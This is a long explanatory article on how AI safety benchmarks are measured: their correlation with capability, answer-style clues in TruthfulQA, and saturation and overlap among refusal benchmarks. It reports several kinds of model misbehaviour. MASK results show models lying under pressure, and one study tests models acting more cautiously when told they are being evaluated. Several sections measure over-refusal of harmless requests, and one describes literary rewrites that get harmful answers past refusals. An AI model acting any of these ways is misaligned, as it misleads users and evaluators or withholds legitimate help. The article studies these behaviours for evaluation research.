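| TruthfulQA (MC1) | Avoiding misconceptions | 81.2% | 0.34 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, as rated by a judging model | 78.7% | 0.38 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | 0.90 |
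| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | 0.75 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | 0.55 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | 0.23 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track ability. To interpret the figures, they note that pairs of ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. That is a low bar for this purpose, because the capability score combines twelve tests and so averages out the quirks of each. If every pair had a correlation of 0.675, a thirteenth test of the same kind would be expected to have a correlation with the sum of the other twelve of

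12 × 0.675 / √(12 + 132 × 0.675) = 0.81

TruthfulQA's figure is almost exactly what another test of general ability would show on this panel. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two responses, has a figure of 62.1%, which counts as high in the paper but is well below what another ability test would show.

WMDP, in the bottom row of the table, shows why the sign of the correlation matters for some purposes and not others. It asks about hazardous knowledge, and fewer correct answers earn a higher safety score. A developer can't raise that score by making a model more capable, so the benchmark is of no use for safetywashing, as the paper says. But general ability predicts the WMDP score about as well as it predicts the QuALITY score.

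All of these figures are imprecise. For 26 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value between about 0.62 and 0.91, and an observed correlation of −0.50 is compatible with a true value between about −0.74 and −0.14. These models were related, so the real ranges are wider.

### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

Ren and colleagues saw a possible pattern in the contrast between ETHICS and the two benchmarks with negative correlations. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right or wrong in an everyday situation, which takes knowledge, and knowledge grows with ability. The other two measure propensity. MACHIAVELLI puts the model in interactive stories and scores the harm it does and the power it seeks, and the sycophancy test checks whether the model changes its answer to suit the person asking.

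The paper calls this only a potential distinction and warns against relying on it without measurement. Results in its appendix support the warning. Among the five parts of ETHICS, the correlation with general ability for chat models ranged from 75.0% for utilitarianism to 38.8% for deontology, which tests duties. The paper treats correlations below 40% as low, so at least one test of moral knowledge did not follow general ability closely. MACHIAVELLI's score for ethical violations had a correlation of −52.9% among chat models and 8.3% among base models, which suggests that the result depends on how developers turn base models into chat models as well as on what the benchmark tests.

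The paper's comparison of two calibration measures has a firmer explanation. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Another, RMS calibration error, compares stated confidence with the actual success rate at each level of confidence. Lower is better for both, so the paper flips them so that higher is better. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation with accuracy across chat models was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error.

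The reason is algebraic:

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the model's actual success rate at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model says 90% on every two-choice question and is right 90% of the time, and another says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. The second term rewards the first model for knowing more. When an analyst compares two calibration methods on the same model, that term causes little trouble, but it dominates comparisons between models. The gap between the measures was smaller on other datasets. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, RMS calibration error had a correlation of 47.9% with accuracy.

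### What the correlation can and cannot settle

A benchmark that ranks models in the same order as an ability score adds little to that score, but the safety gains it measures may still be real. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users hear fewer of them. Ren and colleagues accept this. They advise researchers to work on problems that persist as models grow and leave those that shrink. They also limit the argument to benchmarks that people try to improve on. In *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post summarising the paper, they exempt tests that only check whether a model has reached some dangerous level of ability.

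The TruthfulQA team replied in January 2025, in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, that ability and truthfulness may rise together because of a common cause. A model's score depends partly on what it knows and partly on what they call its truthful orientation, which developers instil in the training that follows text prediction. If every laboratory did this equally well, the remaining differences between models would come almost entirely from knowledge. The correlation with ability would then be close to 1, even if the benchmark had helped the laboratories get there. In the simplest version of this argument, where the score is the sum of two unrelated parts,

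ρ² = (variance of knowledge) / (variance of knowledge + variance of orientation)

so a correlation of 0.81 requires only that knowledge vary about twice as much as orientation across the panel.

The evidence partly supports this reply. Base models score substantially lower on TruthfulQA than chat models with similar results on ability tests, so the later training appears to make models more truthful. But Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of 69.7% among base models, which have not had that training, and the TruthfulQA team acknowledge that recent base models also improve with size. A common cause can therefore explain some of the correlation, but probably not all.

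Release date is another possible common cause. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety training, so the correlation may reflect the history of the industry more than a property of the benchmark. A reader made this point to the authors and added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing a panel with many specially safeguarded models. One author agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for newer models or new training methods, and said the method works best on models built in the same way. A test of incremental validity over ability would need an outcome to predict, such as the rate of false statements in ordinary use, and the paper does not include one.

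Low correlations are easy to over-read as well. A benchmark that gave every model a random number would have a correlation near zero. Chance pulls any correlation towards zero, by roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(D₁ × D₂)

where D₁ and D₂ are the discrimination of the two scores. If a safety benchmark measured nothing except ability but had a discrimination of only 0.25, its correlation with a perfectly reliable ability score would be 0.50. This matters for MACHIAVELLI, where Ren and colleagues report that scores changed little from one model to the next. One reader of their summary post suggested publishing the variance of the safety score across models alongside its correlation. If that variance is tiny, a developer has little to advertise however strong the correlation is.

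The scoring method also matters, as Desai and colleagues later found for safety benchmarks in general. When chat models wrote their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions and GPT-4o judged them, the correlation with capability fell from 81.2% to 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the score also required the answers to be informative. Among base models, the correlation was higher for truth alone (74.7%) than for truth and informativeness combined (49.6%). Any claim that TruthfulQA measures capability therefore applies only to a particular scoring method and panel of models.

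The models in that panel are now old. The strongest was Mixtral 8x22B, and GPT-4o, when scored, was already clearly ahead of every other model tested. The paper's summary post says that TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale among weaker models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy, from getting worse as models become more capable to getting better. The TruthfulQA team's tests in early 2025 support the trend for their benchmark. The top scorers were often the most capable models, and the team judged that the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford database of MC1 responses, lists the benchmark as unsaturated, but its 150 models come from the first version of a public leaderboard. More recent work has extended the idea beyond question sets. For example, a 2026 audit adjusts agent-safety scores for knowledge.

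### Passing without the questions

A high TruthfulQA score may partly reflect skill at taking multiple-choice tests. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory answer 79.6% of the multiple-choice items without the question. The first rule is to eliminate options that mean the same thing, since only one answer can be correct. For example, one item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of its four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. If either were right, both would be, so a test-taker can rule them out. The second rule is to pick the odd one out. A program that used a language model to apply these rules answered about two thirds of the items correctly in practice.

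These rules work only if the model sees the options together. MC1 as first designed prevents this because the software measures the probability of each answer separately. The 81.2% figure came from software of that kind, so elimination and odd-one-out guessing are unlikely to explain it. But showing models the whole list and asking them to choose had become common.

The TruthfulQA team responded with a new version that has one true and one false answer per question. They argued that models had not been exploiting the old format, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new one, which has no extra options to give clues. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 80% with two options and 68% with five. It could gain several points on the old version by eliminating duplicates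 and still score lower there than on the new one.

The two-option version also contains clues to the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on half of the answer pairs without the questions, and it chose the correct answer in 83% of the other half. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for clues that a person could name. They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, the average length of its words or word pieces, and how varied its vocabulary is. A simple statistical classifier using only these features correctly labelled 68.9% of answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing.

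Negation was the main clue to which answers were true. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false answers. The right answer to a question about a popular myth is often "No". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that true answers should not be so easy to identify by style in a general test of truthfulness.

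None of this proves that models use the clues. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can see the question need not rely on shortcuts. Their 83% also came from a model trained for the purpose, and ordinary testing involves no such training. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model on TruthfulQA or similar questions, because the model may then learn the style of true answers.

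Namjoo and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmark. Their method removes the pair that most reinforces the stylistic pattern, refits the classifier, and repeats until the classifier does little better than chance. It then restores any pairs that don't reintroduce the pattern. This left 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The cleaned set ranked 14 models much as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Some of that agreement is automatic, since the 476 pairs make up 60% of the full set.

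A better check used new questions with the clues reversed, so that the false answer had the style of a true one. Llama-3.2-3B trained on the full benchmark got 26.7% of these right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Trained on the cleaned set, it got 45.0%. The cleaning removed much of the problem but apparently not all of it. An earlier attempt to clean another benchmark, HellaSwag, gives reason for caution. The cleaned version was harder for models prompted with the options alone, but Chandak and colleagues found that a trained classifier scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

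### MASK: separating honesty from accuracy

Even without stylistic clues, TruthfulQA would not distinguish a mistaken model from one that says what it "knows" to be false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on *Safetywashing*, built a test for the second case in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is intended to make someone else accept it. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood.

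MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some other goal, and record what it says.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies conflict, the model has no belief on the matter.
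3. Use a judging model to work out which answer each reply amounts to, and compare them by a fixed rule. Honesty compares the statement under pressure with the belief, and accuracy compares the belief with the truth.

In one type of example, the prompt supplies the facts, so the neutral questions are unnecessary. Evasive replies do not count as lies, and neither do replies from a model with no belief. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lies.

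Among leading models of early 2025, that share ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples. Across the 32 models in the paper's full results, the formula from the worked example gives a discrimination of about 0.99, so very little of the spread comes from which items happened to be on the test. That figure doesn't account for changes between runs or for errors by the judging model, whose final verdicts matched manual labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of examples.

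MASK's correlation with capability looks very different from TruthfulQA's. MASK uses training compute, the amount of calculation that went into building a model, instead of a capability score. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but also lie more. The honesty score can also change without any change in knowledge. A short instruction to be honest and truthful raised it by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B.

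Part of the negative correlation comes from the scoring rule. A model with no belief can't lie, so ignorance raises its honesty score, just as answering "No comment" raises a truthfulness score that rewards it. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model with 23.0% accuracy, has the best honesty score in the full results. It lied on 13.1% of examples and was openly honest on only 13.9%. Among examples where a model either lied or was openly honest, Llama-3.2-1B lied 49% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 36%.

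Ren and colleagues anticipated this problem. When they left out examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation with compute weakened, and on the stricter ten-run measure it disappeared. Their data are therefore good evidence that scale alone had not made models more honest under pressure, but weaker evidence that it had made them less honest.

The choice of panel matters here as much as it did for basketball centres. The rank correlation between MASK's own accuracy and honesty scores is −0.55 across all 32 models, but +0.47 among the 13 with accuracy above 70%. Thirteen models are too few to establish even the sign of the second correlation, which could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.11 to 0.81. Still, the result for the whole panel is no reason to assume that the more knowledgeable of two strong models is more likely to lie.

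## Refusal benchmarks that crowd at the ceiling and overlap

Developers have trained models for years to decline harmful requests, and almost every recent model now passes almost every item on some of the best-known refusal benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks also rank models in nearly the same order, so good results on several of them may be weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests.

Five sets come up repeatedly below. The item counts are the ones used in the studies that follow.

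| Benchmark | Content | Items | To pass, a model must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | Conversations in which people tried to draw out harmful answers | 1,000 | Decline |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some of them direct, some inside longer scenarios and some for copyrighted text | 400 | Decline |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | 438 | Decline |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | Decline |
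| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests that look harmful | 1,318 | Answer |

### Crowding near the top

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard from Stanford University that reports the same models' scores on several safety benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used its results to study four benchmarks and ran two more themselves. On the Red Team set, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. On HarmBench, 19 models did. No model reached 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts across 314 risk categories.

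Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found much the same in a release of the leaderboard with 81 models. To study refusal item by item, they began with four sets of harmful requests, but had to drop three, including the Red Team set, because almost every model passed almost every item. The three had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.67 for HarmBench. Their rule was strict, since a response passed only if both judging models gave it the top mark.

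Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this kind of crowding into a number. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the highest level anyone has reached and can no longer be told apart. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the noise expected in that gap:

noise = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

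R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high. Unusually, they set n_eff, the effective number of items, to the square root of the actual number.

Suppose the best model scores 0.99 on a test of 400 items and the fifth-best scores 0.97.

| | Discounted size (20 items) | Full size (400 items) |
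|---|---|---|
| Noise in the gap | 0.044 | 0.0099 |
| R | 0.45 | 2.03 |
| Saturation index | 0.81 | 0.017 |
| Label | High | Low |

The gap is just large enough to pass a conventional 95% test with the full size, but it is less than half the expected noise with the discounted size. The discount divides R² by the square root of the number of items, so it penalises long benchmarks most. Akhtar and colleagues adopted it because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with full sizes the largest would have looked unsaturated however close the scores were. The discount is a reasonable way to compare benchmarks, but it doesn't estimate how much scores vary by chance.

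TruthfulQA's top five models were 6.7 points apart on 817 items. Its saturation index was 0.55, which counts as moderate, but it would be practically zero if calculated with the full number of items instead of the discounted number. Across the whole collection, removing the discount kept the benchmarks in largely the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept the same saturation label.

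The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. LiveBench, a test of general ability, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the models' scores are clustered well below 100% and a better method could separate them again.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks, and 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Without the discount, that number would be lower, probably much lower. The 60 include TruthfulQA and AIR-Bench but none of the five refusal sets in the table above, so the results are only indirect evidence about those sets.

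Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more items mean less noise even after the discount. Benchmarks with free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of a similar age.

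Keeping the test questions private did not help either, which is surprising because a developer can't easily train a model on questions that nobody outside has seen. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Four are enough to show that privacy doesn't guarantee a benchmark will stay useful for long, but too few to rule out that it delays saturation by a useful amount.

A scorer can also push every model to the same end of the scale. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran ForbiddenQuestions with its own scorer, which marked 97.4% of responses unsafe. Four other scorers marked between about 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe. The prompts could still separate the models, but the original scorer marked almost every response unsafe.

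Even a benchmark with scores crowded near the ceiling usually has some useful items left. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in tests of hazardous biology no longer provide information about leading models, but a group of difficult tasks still separates them. Finding such items requires a statistical model of how each item performs.

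### How an item response model works

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different papers. Spagliardi and colleagues use its two-parameter version. The probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its sharpness. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards. When θ equals b, the model passes half the time. Sharpness sets how quickly that changes. If a is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time and a model one unit below passes 27%. If a is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. A fitting program estimates every θ, a and b together from the table of passes and failures.

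In effect, the method replaces the plain count of passes with a count weighted by each item's sharpness. Two models that pass the same number of items can therefore get different ability estimates. If every model answers every item, passing a hard item raises a model's estimate no more than passing an easy one of the same sharpness.

The formula also stretches the top of the scale. On the Red Team set, the 67 models scoring above 0.95 had abilities from 1.19 to 6.06, and Spagliardi and colleagues point out that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can be nearly five units apart. To see where such a gap comes from, suppose all 1,000 items had a sharpness of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A model's ability would then be the logarithm of the ratio of its passes to its failures.

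| Failures out of 1,000 | Raw score | Ability | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.957 | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 5.3 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

The stretching makes differences near the ceiling easier to see, but it enlarges the errors along with the gaps, so it can't add evidence beyond what is in the responses. The difference between 43 failures and one is real but was already clear from the raw scores. The difference between five failures and one is 1.6 units with a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily be luck. On the real benchmarks, ability and raw score put models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

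It is more useful for choosing items. The information that an item provides about a model's ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

which is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. At a sharpness of 1, an item that a model passes half the time provides as much information as 250 items that it passes 99.9% of the time. Most of a saturated benchmark is therefore wasted on strong models. Spagliardi and colleagues had a program pick the most informative next item for each model, and 51 of the 1,000 Red Team items were enough to reproduce the full ranking with a correlation of 0.91. On HarmBench 17 items were enough, but 17 random ones did equally well.

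The items that look sharpest owe part of their ranking to luck, as do the players with the highest three-point percentages. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 models. They then split the models into two halves, found the 25 sharpest AdvBench items using one half, and re-estimated the sharpness of those items using the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness, compared with 38% on HarmBench. When they pulled extreme estimates towards typical values, as a forecaster does for a player on a hot shooting streak, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

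With that correction, rankings based on about ten items chosen for each model correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. This makes frequent testing much easier. But as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, reproducing a long test's results with a short one doesn't show whether the long test predicts safe conduct in use.

### Is a high refusal score good enough?

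A score of 0.957 means 43 failures per 1,000 requests, compared with one at 0.999. That difference would be large for a company whose model receives many such requests, even though it looks trivial in a table.

It is harder to say whether the failures are serious. Spagliardi and colleagues pass a response only if it gets the highest safety rating, so an answer rated slightly below the top fails just as full instructions for a crime would. Some verdicts also change from run to run, typically on 2.8% of items when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested hosted models on one refusal set. Many of those changes would cancel out in the total, but they are a reason not to read much into a handful of failures.

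Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can mean models have mastered a task, if the benchmark is a valid measure of it. High scores on a valid refusal benchmark could therefore mean that models now refuse harmful requests, in which case the test has served its purpose and small differences at the top no longer matter.

Refusal sets mostly contain obviously harmful requests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found an unusual number of openly alarming words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench. It argues that even unskilled criminals rarely describe their aims so plainly. A model could do well on such prompts by reacting to the vocabulary.

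Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* by rewriting harmful requests from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, in literary and scholarly styles while keeping the aim the same. Across 31 models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.84% on the original requests to about 55% on the rewritten ones. The rates for individual styles ranged from 37% to 65%.

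Developers also differed widely. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.7% of the rewritten requests, while several developers' models did so more than 65% of the time. Individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, though models this different could all have looked safe on the original requests.

The 55% figure may be too high. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, under an instruction to mark anything uncertain as unsafe, and a long scholarly answer leaves more room for doubt than a flat refusal. The figure is also not an estimate of how often real misuse succeeds, because the rewritten requests are unlike what most people would send. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. But the strict judging instruction is unlikely to explain most of a rise of more than 50 points. The results are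 strong evidence against the claim that these models had learned to recognise harmful aims in general.

The old benchmarks may still rank models usefully, even if they can badly overstate how often any model will refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included the rewritten requests among their eight benchmarks and found that scores on them correlated with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Across a broad panel, models that are stricter about blunt requests tend to be stricter about disguised ones too.

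A model might also score well because it behaves more carefully during a test. To look for this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction covered every HarmBench item, and in others it covered only the model's weakest category or items with a trigger phrase. They measured how unlikely each pattern of passes and failures was, given the model's estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones stands out even if its total score is normal.

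At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, this check caught at least 80% of the runs with selective caution under each wording of the instruction. It caught only about a third of the runs in which the model was cautious on every item, because such a model looks just like one that is always strict. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs. A model trained to evade these checks might be harder to detect than one following an instruction.

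### How much the benchmarks overlap

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested how much the eight benchmarks overlap. They estimated the ability of each of 134 models on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that could reproduce the correlations between the benchmarks' scores. They settled on three factors, which explained 77% of the variance, compared with 47% for one factor and 69% for two.

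| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model trained for the task | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing rewritten harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
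| TruthfulQA | True answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health questions where harm depends on context | Text matching | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89. By the independence formula from basketball, each has 1 − 0.89², or about 21%, of its variation that the other doesn't explain. The plausible range for that figure would be about 15% to 28% if the 134 models were unrelated, but many are related (36 of the 192 on the full list belong to Alibaba's Qwen line), so the real range is wider. Measurement error lowers correlations, so the true overlap is probably somewhat greater than 0.89 suggests.

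OR-Bench-Hard had correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 with the same two benchmarks, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Independence ignores the direction of a correlation, so OR-Bench-Hard is partly redundant as well. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench together explain about 59% of its variation, leaving 41% unexplained.

The other groupings are odd. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, yet it pairs with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions, and not with HarmBench. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusal but pairs with TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two sets scored by text matching, so the factor named "contextual harm" may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their factor names only summarise which benchmarks move together, and their firm conclusion is that there are at least two dimensions.

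The choice of models in the panel also affects how well the benchmarks agree. The models range from one billion parameters to about a trillion, and the benchmarks may agree well over that range but still rank the five strictest models differently.

### Two blends can look alike

Two benchmarks can correlate highly even if each measures several things. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the HarmBench results. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several item response models to the rest, and checked how well each model predicted the hidden ones.

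With one ability per model, the two-parameter version gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 62%. The best one-ability version, which adds a term for passing by guessing, reached 72%. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, longer scenarios and copyrighted text reached 77%, and using HarmBench's seven subject categories instead gave almost the same result. A model that refuses to help with a burglary may still reproduce copyrighted text, and the total score combines the two behaviors.

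Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. On a few items, models from the two companies had different pass rates even when their overall tendency to refuse was the same. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers instead matched models on their tendency to refuse the relevant type of request. This suggests that models with the same overall tendency differed in how readily they refused particular types of request, although it doesn't rule out real differences between the companies' policies. With only 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, the comparison could easily have missed smaller effects.

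This doesn't conflict with the correlation of 0.89, because two benchmarks that measure a similar mix of tendencies will still rank models similarly. The correlation study used a version of HarmBench with 296 items, about the number left without the copyright requests, so that version may have been more uniform than the full benchmark.

Other studies have found much less agreement. Desai and colleagues report that correlations between benchmarks labelled as refusal tests are often near zero or negative. They predicted individual responses better when they estimated a separate ability for each safety benchmark than when they estimated one ability for all benchmarks with the same label. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also found a median correlation of only 0.22 between safety tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

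Saturation may explain some of the disagreement. When chance causes most of the differences in a saturated benchmark's scores, it pulls the benchmark's correlations with others towards zero, so the benchmark can look independent of them.

### What an average safety score rewards

Leaderboards often combine several benchmarks into one safety score by taking a plain average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that this gives extra weight to any behaviour that several benchmarks measure, and hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

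Suppose a developer makes a model refuse more requests of every kind. Its scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rise by 10 points each, and its score on OR-Bench-Hard falls by 15.

| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average of all three | Average without SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After | 90 | 90 | 65 | 81.7 | 77.5 |

With one test of each kind, the change looks like a step backwards. Adding a second test of harmful requests, which provides little new information, turns it into an improvement. In general, with k overlapping refusal tests and one over-refusal test,

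change in average = (k × gain − loss) / (k + 1)

so the average rises whenever the loss on harmless requests is less than k times the gain on harmful ones. The suite of eight benchmarks has three on the strict side of the refusal factor and one on the other. If all three rose by 10 points, they would outweigh a drop of up to 30 on OR-Bench-Hard.

The average also hides large differences that would matter to a hospital choosing between models. A model with scores of 95, 95 and 55 has the same average as one with 80, 80 and 85, but the first refuses 45% of the harmless requests and the second refuses 15%.

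Saturated datasets barely change the ranking in an average, but they raise every model's score and shrink the gaps between models. HELM Safety, for example, reports the mean of five datasets. If two models differ by 20 points on HarmBench and tie on the other four, their averages differ by only 4 points, and a reader may conclude that they are about equally safe.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how coherent various averages were by trying to recover each one from 25 well-chosen items. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the recovered ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the full one. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing raised all three scores, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average measures strictness, so although it is easy to measure, it would make a poor target, because a model that refused every request would come first.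 Someone who wants a model that is both safe and useful has good reason to combine scores that reward refusal with scores that penalize it, as long as the weights reflect how much each kind of mistake matters. The researchers recommend publishing the separate scores and justifying the weights in any combination.

### Over-refusal as its own measurement

The negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard still allow for some models to do well on both safety and usefulness, because a correlation of −0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The models' over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%.

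That result is weaker than it first appears, because with only 21 unrelated models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46 to 0.41. Harmful compliance was also difficult to score. Two judging models' scores had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on borderline harmful responses, and such noise hides relationships. Together, the two studies suggest that the trade-off is common among current models but not fixed.

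Over-refusal scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal sets. In the 21-model study, several models refused more often on XSTest, an older set built around harmless questions with alarming words, than on OR-Bench.

The older sets are saturating as well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled several responses to each prompt and counted the prompts that a model refused every time. Recent models consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts. FalseReject, a newer set designed to be harder, still distinguished between them, with rates from 15.2% to 45.2%.

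The same study shows that a refusal score may not measure the model alone. Providers often run a separate classifier that can block a request before the model answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier. The combined 23.6% is the right figure for a customer choosing a service, who gets both the classifier and the model, but a researcher studying how training affects the model needs the 6.2%. A club signing a pitcher likewise needs to separate the pitcher's work from the fielders'.

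A high over-refusal score also doesn't mean that a model will often refuse ordinary users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model, Beam, that was relatively cautious about harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, while two other models with downloadable weights refused 2.7% and 4.3%. Some of the refused prompts may have been harmful, so those refusals may have been correct. Beam's caution on sensitive subjects did not carry over to general use, where most requests look nothing like the items in OR-Bench-Hard.

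## Harm benchmarks rerun and rescored

A harm benchmark usually gives each model a single figure, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. That figure would change somewhat if the evaluator chose other requests, sampled the responses again, ran the model on different hardware, or used a different scorer. A longer test reduces only some of this noise.

| Source of noise | What can change | Do more items reduce it? |
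|---|---|---|
| Items | Which requests the benchmark includes | Yes, unless the new items are variants of the old ones |
| Responses | Which of its possible responses the model gives | Yes |
| Serving | Rounding on the hardware, or the model version a provider supplies | Rounding, yes; a wrong version, no |
| Scorer | The judging model, its instructions and the pass mark | Random slips, yes; consistent harshness, no |

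### Repeating the same request

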